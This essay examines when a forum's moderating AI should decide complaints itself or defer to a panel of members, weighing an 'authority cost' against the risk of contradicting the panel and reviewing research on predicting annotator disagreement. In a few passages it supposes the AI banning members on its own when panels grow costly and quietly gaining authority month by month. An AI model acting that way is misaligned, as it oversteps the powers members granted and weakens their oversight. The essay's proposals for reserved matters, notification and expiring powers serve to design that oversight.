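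Courts often divide the work in this way when they review officials' decisions. In *Chief Constable of the North Wales Police v Evans* (1982), a trainee constable had resigned after the chief constable threatened to dismiss him. The threat was based partly on rumours about his private life that he never got a proper chance to answer. The House of Lords held that the chief constable had treated him unlawfully, but it didn't order the police to take him back, because choosing constables was the chief constable's job. Lord Brightman wrote that judicial review concerns how a decision was made, not the decision itself. However, English judges can also strike down a decision that no reasonable authority could have reached.

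False information is the hardest of these faults to classify. If any factual mistake by a panelist made a verdict invalid, ordinary expert error would again be a reason to reject verdicts, and the AI could challenge any verdict by claiming that the panel had misunderstood the post. A narrower rule would invalidate a verdict only if someone gave the panel false evidence on a point that could have changed the result. In the dispute about fake concert tickets, this rule would allow a new vote if a message had been doctored, but not if a panelist wrongly suspected that a genuine message was forged.

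The term also needs care in the deferral rule. Suppose 10% of panels are invalid and each invalid panel costs 1. This raises the cost of convening a panel from 0.2 to 0.3, so the AI would decide the complaint about the moderators itself, at a cost of 0.25. Anyone could then give the AI more power by sabotaging panels. If the forum reliably detects invalid panels and draws new ones, the main cost of an invalid panel is that of repeating it. At a 10% failure rate, a valid verdict then costs 0.2/0.9 on average, or about 0.22, which is still below 0.25, so the complaint goes to the panel.

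### A price or a prohibition?

Many people would object to assigning a numerical value to authority at all. If the forum's rules allow only a panel to ban members, an AI that bans someone has broken the rules, however small the loss.

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave this objection a theoretical basis, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy*. In his view, an authority's directive excludes some other reasons rather than simply being weighed against them, so people who accept the authority stop weighing the considerations the directive was meant to settle. Stephen Perry replied that authoritative reasons need only be weightier than others. If Raz is right, a rule that reserves bans for the panel excludes the cost of convening one from consideration. If Perry is right, a large enough u could represent the same rule.

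Holmes found very little difference, for a "bad man" who cares only about material consequences, between a fine and a tax of the same amount on the same act. For most other people there is a difference, because a tax permits the act and a fine goes with a prohibition. A system that minimises a loss is like the bad man, because it can represent an authority cost only as a tax. It will incur that cost whenever doing so lowers its total loss.

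Suppose the forum sets u at 0.5 for permanent bans. With c at 0.2, every ban goes to a panel, just as a prohibition would require. Then many members go on holiday, and finding 11 panelists becomes so hard that c rises to 0.6. The AI now bans people by itself whenever its mismatch risk is below 0.1, whereas under a prohibition those bans would wait until the members returned.

The designer can meet the objection with a list of reserved matters that takes priority over the loss. The forum might reserve permanent bans, changes to its rules and changes to the AI's own powers. The system first checks whether a decision is on the list. If it is, the panel decides; otherwise the system uses the formula. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart discusses a similar device for legislatures, a statute under which laws on certain subjects take effect only if a plebiscite confirms them. The statute could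 also require a plebiscite for its own repeal. Hart thought it an open question whether the British Parliament could bind itself this way, but a forum can write such a restriction into its rules.

The list has to be short, because a forum that reserved every decision would be back to 11,000 votes a day. Where possible, it should also describe actions rather than subjects, because the AI can hardly mistake a permanent ban for something else. If the forum reserved "posts of political importance", the AI would have to judge which posts those were, and any it missed would be decided without the panel and without anyone noticing.

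### Who may set the authority cost?

The company that supplies the AI shouldn't set u, because a low value means its product gets used more. The founder may also want a low value, at least for complaints about the founder's own moderators. The AI can't learn u from past verdicts either, because they don't show how much members minded when no panel met.

The members have the best claim, because the AI would be exercising their authority. A single panel of 11 is a poor way for them to use it, because its choice would bind later panels on thousands of posts and another panel might choose differently. A vote of all members would be better, with separate values for a few kinds of decision, such as spam, ordinary removals and complaints about moderators. The forum can justify the members' right to hold that vote only by pointing to rules they already accept. Discussing courts that rule on the limits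 of their own powers, Hart similarly says that a legal system can leave some of its rules in doubt as long as it doesn't leave all of them in doubt at once.

Members' silence is weaker evidence of consent than a vote. Hart describes how English courts have sometimes claimed a power nobody had clearly given them, and acquired it because everyone accepted the claim. An AI could similarly acquire authority over the forum if it decided a little more each month and nobody complained. Some members might be content with that, but others might not know that a panel could have heard their case. The forum could distinguish these groups by notifying people when the AI has decided alone and letting them ask for a panel. It could also make the AI's powers expire after a year unless members vote to renew them.

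## Does disagreement among members tell the AI how likely it is to contradict the verdict?

Whatever authority cost the members choose, the AI still needs to estimate its mismatch risk on each post. The forum may have few past verdicts to learn from but a good deal of data on how individual members vote. If a post divides the members, the AI seems likely to guess the verdict wrong, so a designer might measure how divided they are and use that in place of mismatch risk.

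Franc and colleagues' result on refusing to answer shows that a score can replace expected error if it ranks cases in the same order. Vote disagreement is the probability that two members drawn at random would vote differently. If a share p of the members would vote to remove a post, disagreement equals 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.5 when the members are evenly split. It depends only on the members' opinions, whereas mismatch risk also depends on how many people vote, how the forum counts the votes, and how much the AI knows.

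### Four posts

Suppose each member would vote to remove a certain post with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Two members would then disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5. As in Condorcet's calculation, a panel of 11 would remove the post about 75% of the time. If the AI removed the post itself, it would have about a 25% chance of contradicting the panel. This is above the 0.2 threshold for convening the panel, so the AI convenes it.

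Now suppose that the forum has 1,001 members, who would all vote on this post. Vote disagreement is still 0.48. The expected number of votes for removal is about 601, with a standard deviation of about 15.5. The post stays up only if 500 or fewer members vote for removal, and the probability of that is less than one in a billion, so the AI can safely remove the post without a vote. A much smaller increase in size would also be enough. With the same 60/40 split, mismatch risk is about 21% for a panel of 15 and just under 20% for a panel of 17.

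Larger groups also look more divided, as Sasahara and colleagues point out. By their formula, if each of 20 panelists has a 90% chance of voting to remove a post, at least two of them will be on the losing side about 61% of the time, even though the majority will almost always favor removal.

Next, suppose the forum's rules require a two-thirds majority for removal. All 1,001 members vote, so removal needs 668 votes, about 67 more than expected. The probability of reaching that number is less than one in 100,000. The AI should therefore keep the post, although most members want to remove it. Vote disagreement is still 0.48.

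Finally, suppose a panel of 11 has to decide by simple majority on a post that calls a moderator "a proper teapot". Every member knows whether this new slang is affectionate or a vicious insult, but the AI has never encountered it. The AI knows that the panel will be unanimous, but not which way it will vote.

| Post | Vote disagreement | Mismatch risk | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 split, panel of 11 | 0.48 | 0.25 | convenes the panel |
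| 60/40 split, 1,001 voters | 0.48 | almost 0 | removes the post |
| 60/40 split, 1,001 voters, two-thirds rule | 0.48 | almost 0 | keeps the post |
| New slang, panel of 11 | 0 | 0.50 | convenes the panel |

A system that ranked posts by vote disagreement would send the teapot post to a panel last, although that post has the highest mismatch risk of the four.

### Two ways to predict disagreement

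To estimate vote disagreement on a new post, a designer could train a classifier to forecast members' votes and put its forecast into the formula 2p(1 − p), or train a model to predict the disagreement directly. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) compared these two methods in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, using retinal photographs to identify patients whose doctors would disagree about the diagnosis.

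Their theorem relies on the fact that doctors usually know more than the model does. Let O be everything the doctors know about a patient, including medical history and symptoms, and let x = g(O) be the part that the model receives, such as an image. Y records a doctor's diagnosis as a list, with a 1 for the chosen grade and a 0 for every other grade, so its expected value is the list of probabilities of the grades. U is a measure of how spread out those probabilities are. For disagreement, U is one minus the sum of their squares. The two methods then estimate

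direct(x) = E[ U(E[Y | O]) | g(O) = x ]

via classifier(x) = U( E[Y | g(O) = x] )

The direct method computes the disagreement for each possible full record, then averages over the records that would give the model the same image. The classifier method averages the probabilities first, then computes the disagreement from that average.

The theorem assumes that x hides some of the relevant information in O, and that x says nothing about the diagnosis beyond what O already does. It has two parts:

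1. The direct estimate is unbiased. Its average over all patients equals the average of the true disagreement.
2. The classifier-based estimate is too high for any concave U, a class that includes disagreement.

The first part holds because averaging within groups of patients and then across the groups gives the overall average (the law of total expectation). The second holds because a concave function of an average is at least as large as the average of the function (Jensen's inequality). For disagreement, Raghu and colleagues also show that the excess is exactly the variance of each grade's probability among patients who look the same to the model, added up over the grades and averaged over patients.

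With only two options, keep and remove, this becomes simpler. Let θ be the share of members who would vote to remove a post, and let p̄ be the average of θ over all the posts that the AI cannot tell apart from this one. Then

2p̄(1 − p̄) = E[2θ(1 − θ) | x] + 2 Var(θ | x)

The left side is the disagreement computed from the classifier's forecast. The first term on the right is the true average disagreement, and the second is the excess. For the teapot post, θ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.25. The classifier-based estimate of 0.5 is entirely excess.

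Raghu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two equally large groups of points on a line. Each group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one centred at −1 and the other at +1. The people who label a point know its position, but the model gets only its distance from zero.

At position 2, a point belongs to the right-hand group with about 98% probability, so two labels differ only about 3.5% of the time. By symmetry, the same is true at −2, so the direct method can learn the correct disagreement of 0.035 for distance 2. A classifier that gets only the distance cannot tell left from right, so it gives each group a probability of 50% at every distance, and the disagreement computed from those probabilities is always 0.5. This is nearly correct at distance 0.2, where the labels split about 60/40, but far too high at distance 2.

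They also trained neural networks on three harder versions with more groups and dimensions. The direct method was better at picking out high-disagreement points in all three. In one, it scored 71.2% on a ranking measure where guessing scores 50%, compared with 62.0% for the classifier method.

### Why the AI should count the "bias"

For a second medical opinion, it makes sense to call the extra variance a bias. The treating doctor has the patient's history, which the model lacks. A second doctor is useful if the two doctors might disagree, and the information missing from the model doesn't affect whether they would.

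If an AI deciding alone knows only that a point is at distance 2, it will assign the point to the wrong group half the time, even though people who know the position almost always agree. The direct estimate of 0.035 would make this look like an easy case. The classifier's 0.5 overestimates disagreement, but it correctly reflects the AI's uncertainty about which label people would choose. The excess in Raghu and colleagues' theorem is this uncertainty, and it should be counted in mismatch risk.

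For a panel of 11, neither estimate is enough. Suppose the AI forecasts that 60% of votes will be for removal on each of two types of post. On the first type, 60% of members want to remove each post. On the second, the members are unanimous about every post, wanting to remove 60% of them and keep the other 40%, but the AI can't tell which are which. The classifier-based disagreement is 0.48 for both types, but the mismatch risk is 25% for the first and 40% for the second. Having all 1,001 members vote would make the result almost certain for the first type but leave the risk at 40% for the second.

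So the AI could be almost sure how 1,001 members would vote only because it knew that the share was 60%. If its estimate of the share had a standard error of 10 percentage points, there would be about a 16% chance that the vote went the other way. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015), which examines online votes in Germany's Pirate Party, cites a similar objection by the statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues, who argued that models which give each voter the same fixed probability, other than one half, aren't useful because the totals vary too little. The Pirate Party study instead proposes models in which approval rates vary.

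The same arithmetic applies when something sways all the members at once. If the founder makes a speech before the vote, θ may change in a way the AI can't predict, even if it knows what every member thinks today. A better model of the members wouldn't help the AI predict this change, though it would help with the slang.

If a forum records only one vote per post, the votes don't show whether members are divided or whether they agree and the AI can't predict their verdict. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* with a model that gives a 50% chance that a bone will need a cast. All the X-rays with this forecast may be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't, with the model unable to distinguish them. With one label per X-ray, the data look the same in both situations.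 But if two doctors label each X-ray independently, they will disagree on half of the ambiguous ones and on none of the clear ones.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this idea into a training method. Their model predicts two people's answers to the same question and can use the first answer when it predicts the second. If the first answer improves the prediction, the model must have been missing some information. The variance for an answer is

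P(answer) × [P(second person gives it | first person gave it) − P(answer)]

For the teapot post, one vote for removal is enough to predict how everyone will vote, so the variance of θ in the equation above is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. For a post that truly splits the members 50/50, the first vote doesn't help predict the others, so the variance is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. Johnson and colleagues prove that the method measures this variance correctly if the model's predictions of pairs are well calibrated, meaning that each predicted probability matches how often the pair occurs.

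The forum can use this method if it stores individual votes, because each panel casts 11 votes on the same post. Two votes per post are enough to estimate disagreement and variance. But the result of an 11-person vote depends on finer details of the distribution of θ, and Ahdritz and colleagues show that more votes per case reveal more of those details.

### Simulating the panel member by member

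The jury learning system of Gordon and colleagues can provide estimates of both vote disagreement and mismatch risk. It works as follows:

1. Collect votes along with who cast them. Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. There were 17,280 raters in all.
2. Train a model to predict how a particular person would rate a new comment. Theirs resembles a film recommender. It combines a language model's representation of the comment with what it has learned about the rater and the demographic groups the rater belongs to.
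3. Decide who is eligible for the jury, and in what proportions, and draw jurors at random. The forum would draw 11 people from all its members.
4. Predict each juror's vote and combine the votes under the procedure's own rule.
5. Repeat the draw many times. Gordon and colleagues drew 100 juries and used the verdict of the median jury.

In their sample output, 8 of 12 jurors vote "toxic", and 85% of the simulated juries return that verdict. If two thirds of all eligible people would vote "toxic", vote disagreement is about 0.44. The mismatch risk is only 15%, because it depends on how often the simulated juries return a different verdict. If c is 0.2, the AI would act alone because the mismatch risk is below c.

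A model trained on past verdicts would predict new verdicts more directly, but only for the procedure that produced those past verdicts. With jury learning, the forum could increase the number of jurors to 1,001 or introduce a two-thirds rule without retraining the model.

The predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that ignores who is rating. A version that knew the raters' demographic groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so much of the improvement came from learning about individuals. Gordon and colleagues also compared predicted and actual average ratings for 550 groups of ten raters. The average error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. These figures measure errors in scores, so they don't show how often a simulated majority would match a real one.

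The forum would need to make two changes before using the simulated juries to estimate mismatch risk. Gordon and colleagues' model predicts a single rating for each juror, so it would first have to predict the probability of each possible vote. The system would then have to draw each vote at random with that probability instead of always filling in the likelier one. If each of 11 members has a 60% chance of voting to remove a post, filling in the likelier vote makes every simulated panel vote 11 to 0, while random draws correctly produce a majority for removal about 75% of the time.

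The other change would be to train several models and pick one at random for each simulated panel, so that differences between the models show up as different verdicts. The 85% in the sample output reflects only which jurors the system drew, and doesn't account for mistakes the model makes about all the jurors at once. If the model wrongly assumes that "teapot" is affectionate, every simulated panel will keep the post, and the estimated mismatch risk will be zero. Gordon and colleagues say their method can tolerate errors about a few jurors but works less well when errors affect most of them. Using several models helps only if they differ on unfamiliar posts. Johnson and colleagues show that a group of models can be confidently wrong when none of them can represent the true pattern.

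Predicting individuals is also hardest on posts where annotators disagree, which is where it would be most useful. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, a model with a separate output for each annotator did worse on these posts than two simpler models. The paper didn't test jury learning because its data lacked the necessary demographic information. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) got better results by modelling groups of annotators who tend to agree than by modelling each person separately. Modelling groups may suit a forum where most members have served on only one or two panels. The system in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) matched or beat jury learning on every data set and trained about twice as fast.

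### When disagreement is good enough

Vote disagreement is a fair substitute for mismatch risk when a small panel decides by simple majority, its members vote independently, and the AI can estimate from the post roughly how the members are split. Both then rise as the split gets closer to even, so they rank posts in the same order.

| Larger share of members | Vote disagreement | Mismatch risk, panel of 11 |
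|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 55% | 0.495 | 0.37 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Mismatch risk reaches 0.2 when about 62% of members are on one side, which corresponds to a vote disagreement of 0.47. The forum could convene a panel whenever disagreement exceeds 0.47. However, all the posts that need a panel fall between 0.47 and 0.50, so even a small error in the estimate can change the decision. If the AI overestimated disagreement by 0.06 on a post that splits members 70/30, it would convene an unnecessary panel. When the AI has a good estimate of the split, it should calculate the mismatch risk from that instead.

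The threshold for disagreement also depends on panel size. When all 1,001 members vote, even a 55/45 split gives a mismatch risk of less than 0.1%, although disagreement is 0.495. A forum that kept the 0.47 threshold after enlarging its panels would hold many votes whose outcomes were already nearly certain.

Under a two-thirds rule, vote disagreement can rank posts in the wrong order. A panel of 11 needs eight votes to remove a post. If the members are evenly split, disagreement is at its maximum of 0.5, but only about 11% of panels would remove the post. If 68% favour removal, disagreement is lower, at 0.44, but about half of panels would remove it.

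Weighting one kind of error more heavily has a similar effect. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested an inexpensive moderation model on 142,658 comments, treating the share of raters who called a comment toxic as its probability of being toxic. Leaving up a toxic comment counted five times as much as removing a harmless one, so the best policy was to remove any comment with a probability above one sixth, and the hardest decisions were near one sixth rather than one half. Sending people the comments with corrected probabilities closest to one half was slightly worse than choosing comments at random (a loss of 0.554 against 0.546, where lower is better). Sending the comments closest to one sixth reduced the loss to 0.504.

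Disagreement among members' votes doesn't measure the AI's lack of knowledge about new kinds of post, such as the one with the slang. The AI's uncertainty isn't a reliable measure of members' disagreement either. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), a single image model's uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.24 to 0.55 with disagreement among people. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) uses two separate scores for photographs of faces, because one score can't distinguish an ambiguous expression from an unfamiliar kind of image. The forum doesn't need to make that distinction when deciding whether to convene a panel, since either kind of uncertainty can lead the AI to contradict the panel's verdict.

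Discussion can also change the votes. Waters and Hans, in *A Jury of One*, examined 367 American felony trials using questionnaires that the jurors filled in afterwards. Juries convicted in 89% of trials where a large majority favoured conviction on the first ballot, and acquitted in 87% of those where a large majority favoured acquittal. But 24% of jurors said they had changed their minds during deliberation. Munsterman, in *Hung Juries*, reports from the same project that juries acquitted in more than 12% of trials where a large majority first favoured conviction. That is slightly more than the 89% conviction rate allows, so the two reports probably counted the trials differently. Both suggest that an AI predicting the verdict from a large first-ballot majority would still be wrong about one time in ten.

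Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, show how a minority can persuade the majority. In their example, three people choose between options a and b. Two of them each know two pieces of evidence for a and one for b, so they support a. The third knows two pieces for b and one for a, and supports b. The third person disagrees with the majority and shares both pieces for b. The other two now know three pieces for b and two for a, and the group unanimously chooses b. To predict this, an AI would have to know both how each person would vote at first and what each could tell the others.

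If the forum recorded only the votes cast after such a discussion, it would count this case as having no disagreement. Three other people might have ended up unanimously choosing *a*, so the record would make a verdict that is hard to predict look easy to predict. The forum can avoid this by also holding a secret ballot before the discussion. It could use the first ballots to measure how divided members are, and compare them with the final verdicts to learn how often discussion reverses a majority.

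## How well does predicted disagreement work as a deferral signal in experiments?

Vote disagreement is useful to the forum only if the AI can predict it for posts that nobody has voted on. Researchers have trained models to predict disagreement about eye photographs, online comments and political arguments, and the models usually do better than chance. Most of these experiments test only whether a model can tell which cases divide people, and very few test whether handing over those cases would stop an AI from contradicting a group's decision.

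### Doctors and their consensus

Raghu and colleagues, whose theorem favours predicting disagreement directly, tested that method on retinal photographs. Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy from 1 (no disease) to 5, and patients graded 3 or higher need to see a specialist. Most photographs had one to three grades. For more than 20% of the photographs, the grades conflicted on whether the patient needed a specialist.

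In one experiment, neural networks were trained to separate photographs with high disagreement from those with low disagreement. Predicting disagreement directly reached an AUC of 78.1%, where guessing would score 50%. Scores computed from an ordinary classifier's forecast reached 73.4%, or 76.6% after some improvements to the classifier, so the direct method beat its best rival by only 1.5 points.

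Another test used a smaller set of photographs, each with many individual grades, typically more than ten, and a consensus grade that three doctors had agreed on after discussion. The task was to use the scores to identify photographs where the majority of the individual grades differed from the consensus. The best direct score reached an AUC of 81.0%, against at most 79.0% for the classifier-based scores. A network trained only to predict where doctors disagree could therefore predict, to some extent, where a discussion would end differently from a simple vote. A forum whose panels talk before voting could use a similar model to find posts where discussion is likely to reverse an initial vote.

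However, this test compares the members of a group with the group's verdict and doesn't use the AI's own grade. As with the forum post that used new slang, the AI may misread a photograph on which all the doctors agree, and a low disagreement score wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Raghu and colleagues also compared their scores with asking more doctors. They ranked the photographs by how far the individual grades lay from the consensus. The direct scores reproduced this ranking about as well as the grades of five doctors did, and the classifier-based scores about as well as those of four. If five forum members cost five elevenths as much as a panel, polling them costs about 0.09 per post. A model that could replace the poll would save the forum a good deal, because polling adds that cost even for posts that never reach a panel.

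### Two reasons to call a moderator

Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, built a system that can ask for human review for either of two reasons. They trained it on about 316,000 public comments and tested it on about 39,000, all of which at least ten people had rated as toxic or not. A small language model predicts both the majority label and how divided the raters were. The disagreement measure is 0 when the raters are unanimous and 1 when they are evenly split, so a 60/40 split scores 0.8.

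The system uses conformal prediction, a method that replaces a single prediction with a set or range that contains the right answer about 90% of the time. If the set contains both "toxic" and "not toxic", the majority label is uncertain, and the system flags the item for review. It also predicts a range for the disagreement, and flags the item if the top of that range is above a threshold the moderators choose.

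The metric for the uncertainty trigger is the share of flagged comments that the model labeled wrongly, meaning differently from the raters' majority. This share was about 41% with two of the three conformal methods and about 36% with the third. The metric for the disagreement trigger is the share of truly ambiguous comments that the system flags.

The two triggers find different comments. A plain classifier's uncertainty caught at most about 45% of the ambiguous comments and flagged about 28% of the others. For the main comparison, Villate-Castillo and colleagues set the trained disagreement predictors to catch 85% of the ambiguous comments, and the best of these predictors flagged about 56% of the others. Flagging more comments does not fully explain the higher catch rate. If random comments were added to the classifier's list until it included 85% of the ambiguous ones, the list would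 also include about 80% of the others.

Even so, a 56% false-alarm rate is high. If 300 out of 1,000 comments were ambiguous, the system would send 255 of them to a moderator, along with 392 that were not. The rate might be different on an ordinary forum, because about 39% of comments with ten or more ratings were toxic, compared with 8% in the full collection.

For the forum, the raters' majority corresponds to the panel's verdict, so the uncertainty trigger is the one that estimates mismatch risk. When an AI is wrong on 41% of the posts it flags, convening a panel for 0.2 is clearly worthwhile on average. There is no similar figure for the disagreement trigger. Villate-Castillo and colleagues report a single score that combines how often the uncertainty trigger finds errors with how often the disagreement trigger finds ambiguity. It doesn't show how often the AI was wrong about the comments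 it flagged for disagreement, which the forum would need to know.

### Confidence in what?

To check whether a model's confidence is well calibrated, researchers usually count a prediction as right if it matches the majority label. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is a mistake on questions where people disagree, and demonstrates the problem on ChaosNLI, a data set for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

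Suppose 60% of the forum's members would vote to remove each of 1,000 posts. A model that gives "remove" a probability of 60% on every post matches the split in their votes exactly. But the usual measure compares the model with the majority label, which is "remove" on all 1,000 posts, so the model is right every time and looks badly underconfident. If its designer corrects this, its confidence will rise towards 100% and will no longer reflect that 40% of members disagree.

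Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's predictions with people's answers case by case. They measure whether the model correctly predicts how often people give each answer, whether it ranks the answers in the right order, and whether its overall uncertainty matches how much people disagree. This is the right approach for describing the members. But to decide when to convene a panel, the AI needs the probability of a particular verdict, which depends on who votes.

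| What the AI is predicting on a 60/40 post | Correct confidence in "remove" |
|---|---|
| One randomly drawn member's vote | 60% |
| The verdict of a panel of 11 | about 75% |
| The verdict of all 1,001 members | almost 100% |

The usual measure would be wrong for a forum with small panels, although it would be correct for one where everyone votes. A forum with panels of 11 should check its AI's confidence against the verdicts of panels that size.

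### Can language models forecast a split?

Since 2025, much of the research has moved to large language models, which can estimate how people will divide without having seen any votes. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, emotions in online posts, and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. One of their measures is the correlation between predicted and actual variance, p(1 − p). Variance is half of vote disagreement, so the correlation would be the same for either.

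| What people judged | Best language model | Small model trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Negative emotion | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Positive emotion | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.23 | 0.02 |

A correlation of 0 would mean that the predictions were no help, and a correlation of 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly with the real disagreement. The language models' correlations were weak to moderate. On four of the five tasks, a much smaller model trained on thousands of human judgements did better. So a forum that has stored its members' votes should probably train a model on them before relying on a general-purpose one.

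The results also depended on how the researchers asked the model. They either asked it directly what share of people would choose a label, or asked it ten times for the most likely label and counted the answers. Asking for the share gave the better correlation in 95% of comparisons, but counting answers was usually better at predicting the majority label. A forum therefore can't reliably measure how divided its members are by running the same AI 11 times and treating the answers as a panel.

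Ni and colleagues compared ordinary chat models with models built on the same base models but trained to reason at length, through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers such as mathematics and code. On posts where a third or more of the annotators were in the minority, the reasoning models predicted the split more accurately than the chat models in only 18% of comparisons. Making the reasoning models think longer rarely helped. But asking the chat models to reason step by step improved their predictions, so reasoning itself may not explain the reasoning models' worse results.

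The researchers read a sample of the models' explanations to find out why. In 85% of cases, the reasoning model's explanation focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model's explanation took people's different backgrounds into account. Training on problems with one right answer is a plausible cause. But on four of the five tasks, when the prompts contained no examples, the reasoning models had a lower average error on divided posts than ordinary models answering immediately. These models also date from around the beginning of 2025 and are much weaker than current ones.

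In the same experiments, though, reasoning models were more accurate than ordinary models at predicting the majority label in 62.5% of comparisons. Such a model might be good at predicting what a panel will decide but bad at identifying when the panel could easily decide otherwise. An AI that defers to the forum needs both abilities, because it has to identify when its prediction is unreliable.

### Training on the split itself

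In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen-3 and Llama 3.1, to give a label, a reason and a confidence. Part of the training rewarded the models for giving a confidence close to the share of people who chose that label. Before training, Qwen-3's predictions of that share were off by an average of 42 percentage points on sarcasm, 24 on sentiment and 27 on offensiveness. Afterwards, they were off by 15 or 16 points on all three. Ordinary training on majority labels made the model almost as accurate at choosing labels, but its predicted shares were still off by 20 to 25 points.

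The correlation between Qwen-3's predicted shares and the human ones rose to between 0.70 and 0.77. This can't be compared directly with the much weaker figures of Ni and colleagues, because it measures something easier. A model that can only identify which posts most people find offensive will get a good correlation with the share who find them offensive, even if it can't distinguish a 60/40 split from a 90/10 split.

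The skill also transferred poorly. After training on offensiveness, the model's correlation on sarcasm was 0.35, compared with 0.34 for the untrained model. Training on sarcasm lowered the correlation on offensiveness from 0.58 to 0.53. So a forum's model trained to predict disagreement over insults may not predict disagreement over political satire.

An error of 16 percentage points can easily change who decides. If the AI predicts a 76/24 split on a post where the real split is 60/40, it will estimate the mismatch risk for a panel of 11 at about 3%, although the real risk is 25%. It will then decide the post itself when it should have convened the panel.

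However, some of the measured error comes from having too few raters. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 15 teams tried to predict people's judgements of irony, sarcasm, paraphrases, and whether one statement follows from another. On irony, the winning system's predictions of the share of raters who would call a reply ironic were off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that made the same prediction every time. But only about five people rated each reply. If 30% of all people would call a reply ironic, the share among five random raters will differ from 30% by about 17 points on average, so even a perfect forecast of public opinion would have seemed quite inaccurate.

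The teams also had to predict each individual's answer. On irony, the winner was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. Results were much better on two small data sets where the same four people had judged everything. In one of these, which asked whether one statement follows from another, the best system cut the error rate from about 35% to 12%. The leading systems on these data sets also used the annotators' written explanations for their labels, which a forum could collect for past posts but wouldn't have for a new one.

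The irony data, with 506 annotators, are closer to the forum's situation, but each annotator supplied about 186 labels on average, while most forum members may have served on only one or two panels. The competition also didn't test predictions for people absent from the training data, a limitation that Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge. A forum that draws its panels at random will regularly have to predict the votes of members who have never served.

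Some evidence favors predicting disagreement directly over predicting each person's answer first. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) studied which human values people see behind an argument. One person may think an argument for a multi-party political system appeals to equal opportunity, while another may think it appeals to achievement and personal security. The researchers trained some models to predict each of four annotators' answers, which could then be compared, and others to predict directly whether the four would disagree.

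The researchers measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the disputed cases and flags few undisputed ones. Llama 3.1 scored 0.80 when it predicted disagreement directly and 0.30 when it predicted each individual's judgment, while random guessing scored 0.51. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers balanced the data for the direct method by adding paraphrased arguments, which they couldn't do for the other method.

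This seems to conflict with the competition, where the three best systems all predicted individuals' labels first and calculated the shares from them. The difference may be due to the information the models had about each person. The Llama model received only an identification number for each annotator, whereas the top two competition systems received examples of each person's earlier labels. These examples greatly improved the winner's results, while demographic information made almost no difference. So predicting members' votes one by one looks worthwhile if the forum has long voting records for them. Otherwise the direct method is probably better.

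### Slips, unclear posts and opposed values

All these methods predict how much people will disagree, but two posts with the same score may need different treatment. *Beyond Majority Voting* groups the causes of disagreement into faults in the labelling process, such as careless work or unclear instructions; ambiguous texts; and differences in people's perspectives. On the forum, members might split 70/30 over a long post because some missed an insult in the last line. They might split the same way over "You'll regret this", which could be a threat or a joke between friends, or over political satire that everyone understands but not everyone wants on the forum.

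The cause of disagreement doesn't affect mismatch risk, because a verdict that depends on which panelists read to the last line is as hard to predict as one that depends on which panelists like satire. But the cause does affect whether a panel is the best remedy.

Carelessness can account for much of the disagreement between readers. Raghu and colleagues cite research on tuberculosis in which radiologists disagreed with their colleagues 25% of the time and with their own earlier readings 20% of the time. If the repeated readings were independent, lasting differences between the radiologists explain only about 5 of the 25 points. A panel of 11 reasonably careful readers can correct such slips because their mistakes partly cancel out, but the forum could correct many of the slips with less effort by highlighting the last line of the post.

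Ambiguity often calls for more information. If eleven people don't know whether "You'll regret this" was a joke, voting won't tell them, and they would do better to read the rest of the conversation or ask the author. Discussion helps if somebody has noticed something that the others missed. In *Cicero* (2018), crowd workers argued over several rounds about difficult language tasks with right answers, and became much more accurate than workers who used an earlier, one-round system. One worker with a good argument could persuade the others of the right answer.

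More information won't settle the dispute about satire, because the members want different kinds of forum. But the panel has the authority to decide whether the post stays, and it exists to settle this kind of disagreement. It may also be able to reduce future disputes. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a system that uses a disagreement score to find cases where people's differing standards are the main source of uncertainty. Participants then discuss such a case and write a guideline for similar ones, instead of only deciding it. If the forum copied this, it would first have to decide whether 11 members may write rules for later panels.

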